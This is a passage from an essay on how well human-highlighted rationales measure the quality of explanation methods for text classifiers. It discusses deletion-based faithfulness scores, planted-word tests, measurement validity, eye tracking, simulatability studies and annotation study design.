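The first correction is a simplified form of their equation. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 for the full text, 0.90 for the rationale alone, 0.75 for the text without the rationale and 0.60 for no text. Uncorrected sufficiency is 0.95 and comprehensiveness is 0.20, which makes the rationale look sufficient but far from comprehensive. The null difference, which is the drop in probability from the full text to no text, is 0.35, so corrected sufficiency is 0.86 and corrected comprehensiveness is 0.57. An empty rationale always has a corrected sufficiency of 0.

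The correction removed a trend that had suggested better models relied less on human evidence. Before it, human rationales had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa than with much simpler models on five of the six datasets. The model's bias towards one answer also explained most of why removing the human rationale had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones on FEVER.

Carton and colleagues also measured RoBERTa's accuracy on inputs containing only the marked words, and how the scores changed as they removed marked words at random. The table gives their overall assessments.

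| Dataset | Share of text marked | Rationales meant to be complete? | How well rationales support accuracy | Main pattern in the marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 19.1% | Yes | Poorly | Redundant |
| SST | 34.6% | Yes | Poorly | Redundant |
| Movie Reviews | 11.3% | No | Well | Redundant |
| MultiRC | 22.9% | Yes | Well | Depend on one another |
| FEVER | 24.0% | No | Well | Some irrelevant |
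| e-SNLI | 25.2% | Yes | Mixed | Depend on one another |

The SST result needs some caution because Carton and colleagues used an algorithm to derive those rationales from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, rather than asking people to highlight them.

MultiRC and SST had nearly the same sufficiency, but the model became more accurate on MultiRC and less accurate on SST when given only the marked words. A fall in the probability of the model's original answer isn't always bad, since that answer may have been wrong and removing irrelevant text can lead the model to a better answer.

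These results give the hidden premise limited support. Removing human rationales affected RoBERTa more than it affected the simpler models, so the most accurate model did depend on the marked words. But accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much it depended on them. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data while the scores of the human rationales kept changing, so two versions of a model can be equally accurate but rely on the marked words to different degrees.

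### Planting a word that decides the label

Bastings and colleagues created texts for which they knew what the model relied on. For their simplest test, they invented two words, #0 and #1, and inserted one at a random position in ordinary texts. The inserted word determined the label, regardless of the rest of the text. They added these altered texts to the original training data, making it 20 per cent larger, and trained a model on the mixture.

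In two harder versions, the model needed two planted words. In one, #0 or #1 determined the label only if another invented word was also present. In the other, #0 and #1 both appeared, and their order determined the label. The experiments used three datasets, covering film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews and toxic comments.

They then checked that the model had learned the rule. BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent on test texts that all contained planted words. A BERT trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same texts, no better than guessing, so nothing in them except the planted words indicated the label. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

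A method's score is its precision, the share of its top *k* words that were planted, where *k* is 1 or 2 depending on the rule. On SST-2 with the one-word rule, Gradient ranked the planted word first in 99 per cent of texts. An annotator who thought she was reading film reviews would have no reason to mark #0, so scoring that top word against human rationales would have given Gradient almost no credit for being right.

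The results depended heavily on the details of each method, and also on the model. When the researchers averaged the components of the gradient vector instead of taking its length, Gradient's precision on SST-2 fell from at least 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.45. With the one-word rule, multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding found every planted word in an LSTM, an older kind of network, but only 29 per cent of them in BERT.

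Planted words are easier to find than ordinary evidence, which may be spread across a whole sentence. A method is unreliable if it misses a word that decides the label by itself, but it may find such words and still rank ordinary words badly. Bastings and colleagues also used only one training run per model and tested only BERT and the LSTM.

A newer benchmark applies the same idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, but not to text. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) separate two meanings of "ground truth": the features that really determine the label, and the features that influence the model, even if it has learned something wrong. They test explanations against the second kind, whereas human rationales are at best an estimate of the first.

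They tested nine widely used methods and found significant limitations. Their framework builds on earlier work with artificial images of birds, made of parts such as beaks and wings, in which the importance of part *j* is

*g*ⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without part *j*)

This is essentially how Occlusion scores a word, so a benchmark that uses this formula favours methods that work by deletion. Like the removal test for annotators, the formula also gives no credit to two parts when either one alone is enough to produce the model's answer.

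### Do the two kinds of test rank methods the same way?

Bastings and colleagues tested Gradient, LIME and Integrated Gradients with BERT on SST-2, and so did Chiang and Lee. The table compares the precision for planted words with the range of kappas across Chiang and Lee's seven instructions.

| Method | One planted word | Word in context | Ordered pair | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
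| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.39–0.42 |
| LIME (3,000 altered texts) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from a mask token | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from zero | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.34–0.47 |

Gradient beats LIME both at matching people's annotations and at finding planted words. Integrated Gradients matches people better than LIME under every instruction, but it is much worse at finding planted words. On annotations collected with the removal test, it also matches people better than Gradient does, so a researcher with only those annotations would choose Integrated Gradients, the method that did worst at finding planted words.

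This conflict may come partly from differences in the code. Chiang and Lee scored each word by the length of the summed gradients, whereas Bastings and colleagues multiplied the averaged gradient by the change in the word's embedding. A similar difference more than halved the precision of the Gradient method, so the two versions of Integrated Gradients could behave quite differently. Running the same code on both tests would allow a fair comparison.

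The results from DeYoung and colleagues avoid this problem, because they scored the same word rankings from the same models on both agreement with people and comprehensiveness. On five of their seven datasets, attention came first of the three methods on agreement and last on comprehensiveness. On two of these, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, every comprehensiveness score was below 0.05, so the order means little. On MultiRC and CoS-E, as on Movie Reviews, the two measures rank the three methods in opposite orders.

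LIME may have an unfair advantage on comprehensiveness because both delete words. But this can't explain why attention also scored lower than gradients, which don't delete words.

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* also reports a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people. Sun (2026) reprints the paper as a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the thesis is not independent evidence. The span explanations agreed better with people, were simpler, and helped more in predicting the model's output. The trade-off may arise because spans include the surrounding words that people like to mark, even when deleting those words hardly affects the model.

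The study covers only two datasets, FEVER and SNLI, and the trade-off is not inevitable. When a model relies on the evidence people use, one method can do well on both measures, as LIME did on e-SNLI in DeYoung and colleagues' results.

### Faithfulness measures disagree too

If a faithfulness measure replaces human rationales, the ranking of explanation methods still depends on which measure is used. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets but worse on sufficiency on five of them. Most of the sufficiency differences were small, between 0.009 and 0.015, but gradients led by 0.111 on e-SNLI.

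Both measures can be right, as this example shows. Suppose a model gives "Never dull and often brilliant" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and two methods each select one word. The probabilities are again invented. Sufficiency is on DeYoung and colleagues' scale, where lower is better.

| Word selected | Probability with only this word | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
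|---|---|---|---|---|
| *brilliant* | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| *never* | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

*Brilliant* does better on sufficiency because it is enough for a positive label by itself, while *never* does better on comprehensiveness because removing it leaves a review that calls the film dull. Which word better explains the decision depends on whether an explanation has to be enough for the label or necessary for it.

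Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such conflicts can arise between any two of three measures: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity tests whether the scores predict the size of a change in the model's output:

infidelity = average of (*φ*·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *φ* is the list of importance scores, *I* is a random change to the input and *s* is the model's score for its answer. Lower is better. A method that ranks the words perfectly can still do badly, because the sizes and signs of its scores also have to be right. Gradient would be at a disadvantage, since its scores are never negative.

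Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Before choosing a measure, a researcher has to specify what an explanation is supposed to show about the model, which changes to the input would test that, and how to combine the results. In the United States, for example, lenders who refuse credit must tell applicants the principal reasons. A measure for these notices has to fit what "principal reason" means to the applicant and in law, and mathematics alone can't settle that meaning.

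This seems better than looking for one measure that is always right, but a measure can fit the claim and still be unreliable, for example because deleting words produces strange texts. Planted words can help check a measure's reliability, since a good measure should give a better score to a method that finds them than to one that doesn't.

How reasonable an explanation looks is a poor basis for choosing a method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. When explanations differ this much, a researcher can often find one that looks reasonable, however the model reached its prediction.

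### What human rationales can still test

Plausibility is sometimes what a researcher should measure. If a doctor uses highlights to find the result in a long trial report, the highlighted words have to contain the result, and how the model found them matters much less. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility and faithfulness are useful for different purposes, but they object when researchers measure one and claim to have shown the other.

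Human rationales can also help test whether a model is right for acceptable reasons, provided the researcher has separately shown that her explanation method is faithful. She might first plant words in the training data of a similar model and confirm that the method finds them. She would then apply the method to the real model and compare the result with human rationales, so that agreement measures the model rather than the method. In the *sequel* example, the token F1 of 0.33 would count against the model, and the developer could investigate the word the method ranked highest.

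She would have to repeat the first step for each kind of model. Bastings and colleagues found that Gradient identified nearly every planted word in BERT on SST-2, but only about half of them in the LSTM when the rule involved two words.

Low agreement with human rationales would not prove that the model is at fault. Carton and colleagues point out that a mismatch can mean either that the model misuses the evidence or that the human rationale leaves some of it out. For example, a model may base a positive label on praise that the annotator didn't mark but that is still good evidence for the label.

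High agreement with annotators doesn't show that a model's reasons are acceptable either, because that depends on what the model is for. A rating of "3 out of 10" is excellent evidence that a review is negative, and a careful annotator might well mark it. But a model that depends on ratings will be of little use on reviews without them.

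## What valid use of human rationales would require

Whether human rationales are valid depends on the conclusion a researcher draws from them. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes this principle from Samuel Messick, a theorist of testing, who held that researchers should validate the inferences they draw from a score rather than the test itself. Film-review rationales, for example, can be good evidence that a method highlights words readers find relevant, but almost no evidence that it describes how a model works.

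In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain how social scientists check such inferences. They use the word "construct" for something a researcher wants to measure but can only infer from what she can observe. One of their examples is software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. It is supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but many versions predict the cost of a patient's care instead. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs, partly because of unequal access to care, and only 18 per cent of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Cost would have been a poor measure of need even if the figures had been perfectly accurate.

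In human rationales, the highlighted words are an observable measure of a construct, the evidence for a label. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so researchers who call the highlights "ground truth" assume the validity they should be trying to establish.

AI evaluations often lack evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 on the 46 papers reviewed twice.

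### What each conclusion needs

Researchers use agreement with human rationales to support three different conclusions.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What human rationales contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The method picks the words people consider evidence | Rationales that fit a stated definition of evidence, and a ranking that holds for other annotators and reasonable protocols | The standard of comparison |
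| The method helps its users | People do a task better with the explanations than without them | At most a cheap first check, if studies show that methods with higher agreement help people more |
| The method reveals the model's reasons | Tests on models whose reasons the researcher knows, such as models trained with planted words | Nothing direct |

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also starts from the claim and then chooses which kinds of validity to check. It leaves out criterion validity (agreement with an established standard) because no such standard exists for the properties it examines. There is no established standard for the evidence people use either, so researchers have to combine several weaker kinds of support.

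### Whether the instructions fit the concept

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. They think machine-learning researchers tend to skip the second, which they call the systematized concept. Applied to film reviews, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | The evidence that a review is positive |
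| Systematized concept | Either the fewest words from which most readers would still call the review positive, or every word that makes readers more confident that it is |
| Instrument | The instructions, examples, interface and rule for combining marks |
| Measurements | The words marked in each review |

The two definitions in the second row correspond to sufficient and comprehensive rationales. If a researcher asks only for "important" words, each annotator has to choose which definition to follow.

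A precise instruction can still miss part of the concept, a problem that *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) calls slippage between levels. For example, the removal test misses evidence when a review contains several good reasons for its label.

A researcher could use new readers to check whether rationales are sufficient and comprehensive. One group would see only the marked words and another only the rest of the text, and both would guess the label. The first group should nearly always be right if the rationales are sufficient, and the second should do little better than chance if they are comprehensive. A third group should see the same number of randomly chosen words, because any fragment of a review may reveal its label. This is a human version of the deletion tests, with the advantage that a flaw in the model can't make a good rationale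 look bad.

### Reliability

Jacobs and Wallach consider a measure reliable if it gives similar results when repeated. They focus on repeating a measurement over time and leave out agreement between raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods. Researchers who collect rationales usually measure agreement between annotators but don't have the same annotators mark the same text again later. They need both, because agreement shows whether other annotators would give similar marks, while repeated annotation shows how much of the disagreement is stable.

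Neither kind of reliability reveals an error that everyone shares, such as one caused by a click-only interface. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, men more than women. Collecting more profiles would not remove that error.

Ratings of explanations can also be reliable without measuring what their names suggest. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people rated six qualities of explanations of whether reviews were fake. The questions within the scales for cognitive load, satisfaction and decision support agreed well with each other (Cronbach's alpha between 0.85 and 0.87). But ratings of the six qualities overlapped so much that many pairs failed a standard test of whether they were distinct. People may have been rating their overall impression each time, so a high score for "decision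 support" would be weak evidence that an explanation supports decisions.

### Eye movements and written explanations

If highlights capture the evidence people use, they should agree with other measures of it. One alternative is to record where people look.

The webcam study by Brandl and colleagues used recordings of 126 people reading in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German. Participants saw a question before and while reading each text. The texts averaged 80 to 97 tokens, depending on the language. For each word, the researchers divided the time a person spent looking at it by that person's total for the text, then averaged the results across people. These averages agreed only modestly with the answers that crowd workers had marked, although both gave similar rankings of explanation methods.

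Some of the mismatch between people's gaze and the answers they marked came from errors in the camera-based eye tracking. When ten people used the same laptop under controlled lighting, the tracking software's accuracy still ranged from 11 to 70 per cent. It averaged 20 per cent for the four who wore glasses and 54 per cent for the others. On a small set of English texts, the software tracked unpaid volunteers more accurately than crowd workers, and the volunteers' gaze was also a better guide to the marked answers.

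People look at words for several reasons, so better cameras would solve only some of the problems with gaze data. Participants who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer wrongly, so a long look can indicate confusion as well as evidence. Gaze also matched the marked answer less well when the answer came late in the text, perhaps because people read everything before it and stopped once they found it.

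The study supports using highlights to locate the answer to a question. It provides much less evidence about highlights that justify a film-review label, because a review has no single answer for readers to find. In a comparable study of sentiment, researchers would record people's gaze while they decide on the label and ask other people to highlight the evidence.

Written explanations are closer than highlights to the reasons a person would give. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the explanations left out many of the words that the same people had highlighted. Even where the two agree, they may contain the same after-the-fact justification, because one person produced both. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has validated can give "a false sense of security".

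Two measures may also agree because they share a format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. In some cases, benchmarks with similar designs agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

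Desai and colleagues based their analysis on a design by Campbell and Fiske (1959), in which researchers measure every concept with every method. A simple version for rationales would measure two concepts, evidence for the label and words that merely stand out, each by highlighting and by gaze. The words people highlight as evidence should match the words they look at when searching for evidence more closely than they match the words people highlight as standing out. If they don't, the rationales may mainly record striking words.

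### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An explanation might help a user in many ways, but researchers most often test whether it helps people predict what the model will do. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) describes the usual measure, called simulatability:

simulatability = accuracy with the text and explanation − accuracy with the text alone

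Few explanation methods have done well on such tests. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five methods on text and tables and found clear benefits in only two cases. LIME helped people predict a model's decisions on tables, and a method based on typical examples helped them predict how its decisions would change when the input changed. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, so asking users whether they like an explanation cannot replace testing it.

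In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. A short stretch containing a peak or a dip determined the class, and a heatmap highlighted all or part of that stretch. The heatmap did not show whether to look for a peak or a dip, so participants had to learn the rule. They made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of overlap between the heatmap and the decisive stretch.

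| Overlap | Participants | Correct predictions without feedback | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower with 70 per cent overlap than with a fully correct heatmap (95 per cent confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2 points). The difference between 85 and 100 per cent overlap was inconclusive, and reducing overlap from 70 to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference. Even with fully correct heatmaps, many people's accuracy stayed close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

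This makes it doubtful that users would notice a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in token F1 between two methods. But the evidence is indirect because the experiment used graphs instead of text, had no real model, and varied how correct the explanations were rather than how well they agreed with human rationales.

Text creates a further difficulty because the explanation can give away the answer. Someone who sees *dreadful* highlighted in a film review will guess that the model said "negative", and will usually be right because the model is usually right, even if they have learned nothing about the model. In *UNIREX* (2021), five people guessed a sentiment model's label from its rationale, so a method could do well just by picking strong sentiment words. The five also agreed little with each other, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.25 on the model's label and 0.16 on how plausible the rationale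 was. This suggests that user judgements can be as noisy as the rationales they are meant to check.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) uses a task that participants can't solve as easily by relying on plausible words alone. They guess whether a classifier will call a hotel review fake, then edit the review to make the classifier less confident. In one example, the explanation links *My* and *family* to fake reviews. Few annotators would mark those words as evidence of a fake, but a participant can test the link by deleting them.

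Researchers have begun to replace the human participants with language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave GPT-5-mini another model's answer to a question about a passage and asked it to predict that model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. They used 1,204 pairs of questions and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

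| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most influential word or short span | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Single-word explanations barely helped the predictor, although human rationales are most often used to test explanations of this kind. The task may be partly responsible, since a word that mattered for one question can be irrelevant to the next. Sentence and word explanations might compare differently if the predictor had to anticipate the effect of changing the text.

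Llama's step-by-step reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by an average of 18.2 points. So about three-quarters of its benefit doesn't depend on the reasoning being Llama's, and probably comes from information about the passage. Researchers who test explanations on people should include the same control, by giving some participants an explanation of a different model.

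None of these studies tested whether methods that agree better with human rationales help users more. Researchers could test this by training two film-review classifiers, one that relies on a planted word and one that relies on sentiment words. The test reviews would contain a planted word and sentiment words that point to opposite labels. Participants would predict a classifier's label after seeing either the planted word or the sentiment words highlighted, regardless of which classifier they were predicting. If sentiment highlights help people predict the second classifier but mislead them about the first, agreement with human rationales is useful only when the model relies on the evidence people use.

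### A study that could test a ranking

To conclude that one method picks human evidence better than another, a researcher needs to know whether its lead survives a change of protocol. This depends on a quantity called the method-by-protocol interaction. We can write the average score of method *m* under protocol *p* as

score(*m*, *p*) = overall average + method effect + protocol effect + interaction(*m*, *p*)

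The protocol effect raises or lowers every method equally, so it cancels when we subtract one method's score from another's. Only the interaction can change their order. In these two invented experiments, A and B are explanation methods:

| | Dragging | Clicking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, method A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Experiment 1, method B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Experiment 2, method A | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
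| Experiment 2, method B | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

In experiment 1, clicking lowers both scores by 0.20, but A still leads by 0.05. In experiment 2, the two methods' average score falls by only 0.03, but A goes from leading by 0.06 to trailing by 0.04. A researcher who looks only at how far a protocol moves the scores would worry about experiment 1, even though the ranking changes only in experiment 2.

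Chiang and Lee's published averages for film-review sentences allow a rough estimate of these effects. Across all five methods and seven instructions, differences between methods account for about 80 per cent of the variation in the averages, differences between instructions for 10 per cent, and chance and the interaction between method and instruction together for 10 per cent. Among the three gradient methods, which are the candidates for first place, methods account for roughly 15 per cent, instructions for 30 per cent, and the interaction and chance for 55 per cent. The interaction can't be separated from chance in the published averages because each instruction had only one set of annotations.

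A new study could separate them by collecting two independent sets of annotations under every protocol:

- **Texts:** 200 short texts, half of them film-review sentences and half from another task, with every text annotated under every protocol.
- **Protocols:** the four combinations of dragging or clicking with a vague request or a removal test, since earlier experiments suggest that both choices matter.
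- **Annotators:** six people per text under each protocol, randomly assigned to the protocol and then split into two groups of three. Some would mark the same texts again a few weeks later.
- **Methods:** the five that Chiang and Lee compared, plus random scores and a fixed list of sentiment words as controls.
- **Models:** several training runs of BERT and at least one current language model.
- **Scores:** average precision, and kappa at several fixed values of k, so that longer rationales don't automatically change the cut-off.

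This requires 4,800 annotations. At 40 seconds each, they would take about 53 hours and cost $800 at $15 an hour. Chiang and Lee's rate of eight cents per annotation would reduce the cost to $384, but that is only $7.20 an hour.

To separate the sources of variation, the researcher would score each method against each annotator and subtract B's score from A's. For text *t*, protocol *p* and annotator *a*, the difference is

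*D* = *d* + *δ*ₚ + *γ*ₜ + *α*ₐ + *ε*

Here *d* is A's average lead, *δ*ₚ is how far the protocol changes that lead, *γ*ₜ and *α*ₐ are the same for the text and the annotator, and *ε* is everything else. If these parts are independent, each annotator works under one protocol, and everyone in that protocol marks all its texts, the variance of the estimated lead is

σ²(*δ*)/*P* + σ²(*γ*)/*T* + σ²(*α*)/(*PA*) + σ²(*ε*)/(*PTA*)

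for *P* protocols, *T* texts and *A* annotators per protocol. The next table assumes standard deviations of 0.04 for protocols, 0.20 for texts, 0.05 for annotators and 0.30 for the rest.

| Protocols | Texts | Annotators per protocol | Total annotations | Standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 100 | 3 | 1,800 | 0.029 |

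With one protocol, no number of texts or annotators can bring the standard error below 0.04, because all the annotations share the same *δ*ₚ. Six protocols give a more precise estimate with far fewer annotations. This calculation treats the protocols as a sample of those a researcher might reasonably have used. If she wants a conclusion only about the removal test, its effect on the lead is part of what she is estimating rather than error.

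The researcher should also report how certain each rank is. She can estimate this with a bootstrap, which draws texts and annotators at random, with replacement, and ranks the methods again, perhaps 1,000 times. It should keep each annotator's marks together, just as Desai and colleagues resampled whole families of models. If a method's rank varies from first to third in the middle 95 per cent of the draws, she can't call it the best.

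Bootstrap intervals can change what a study concludes. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether rationales for court decisions were sufficient. When given examples, most models agreed with a legal expert at a kappa conventionally called "fair". But with only 30 documents, the intervals showed that these scores were unreliable.

Comparing the two groups under each protocol shows how much the rankings vary by chance. With only four protocols, the study could detect a large effect of dragging or of the removal test, but it could not estimate precisely how much rankings vary across protocols in general.

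### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to make human rationales better evidence, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report the whole protocol | Others can judge the rationales and repeat the work | Some extra writing, with no improvement to the rationales themselves |
| Use a precise operational definition | Annotators apply the same concept | The researcher has to choose one concept and test the wording, and may exclude real evidence |
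| Use an interface that raises consistency | Fewer arbitrary differences in the length of marks | Slower or less natural marking, and possibly a narrower concept |
| Keep every annotator's marks | Others can combine them differently and see minority views | More annotators, and mistakes remain mixed with real differences |

Full reporting is the easiest remedy. A useful report would include the exact instructions, examples and interface, as well as pay, exclusions, whether annotators saw the label, and the scores of random and human baselines. Bean and colleagues also recommend that researchers who reuse a dataset analyse its strengths and limitations for the new purpose. For example, annotators were allowed to skim when producing the original film-review rationales, which made sense for training data but not for a test.

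The explanation method's assumptions also need to be reported. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as which input counts as "nothing" or which altered texts count as similar, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Two papers that both use Integrated Gradients can test different methods if their assumptions differ.

A precise definition of a rationale improves the annotations, but the right definition depends on what the researcher wants to test. To test whether highlights let a busy reader check a label, she should ask annotators for the fewest words that are enough to support it. To test whether a method finds all the evidence, she needs comprehensive rationales, which take longer to collect and will probably produce more disagreement about borderline words.

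Raising agreement is riskier, because the easiest way to do it is to restrict what annotators can mark. If a researcher told annotators to mark only adjectives, they would agree almost perfectly on *worst* and *dreadful*, but they would have nothing to mark in "I walked out after an hour", which is excellent evidence. In Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, making people click and asking only for "words" raised agreement but also shifted the marks towards adjectives, so some of the rise may have come from a narrower idea of evidence. The test with new readers can help to detect this. If they guess the label from the marked words less accurately than before, the annotators are agreeing more but leaving out useful evidence.

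Keeping individual marks avoids forcing a consensus, but a few annotators give only a rough estimate of how opinions are distributed. If 40 per cent of people would mark a word, the chance that none of three annotators marks it is 22 per cent, and the chance that all three do is 6 per cent. Averaging more people helps, as the Spearman–Brown calculation showed, but researchers still need annotators to explain or repeat their marks to tell minority views from mistakes.

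Researchers should define what they want to measure before they design the interface, because a restriction such as clicking single words makes sense only if single words are what they want to measure. Whatever they decide about the other remedies, they can publish the protocol and every individual mark, which lets others test a different rule for combining the marks without collecting new data.
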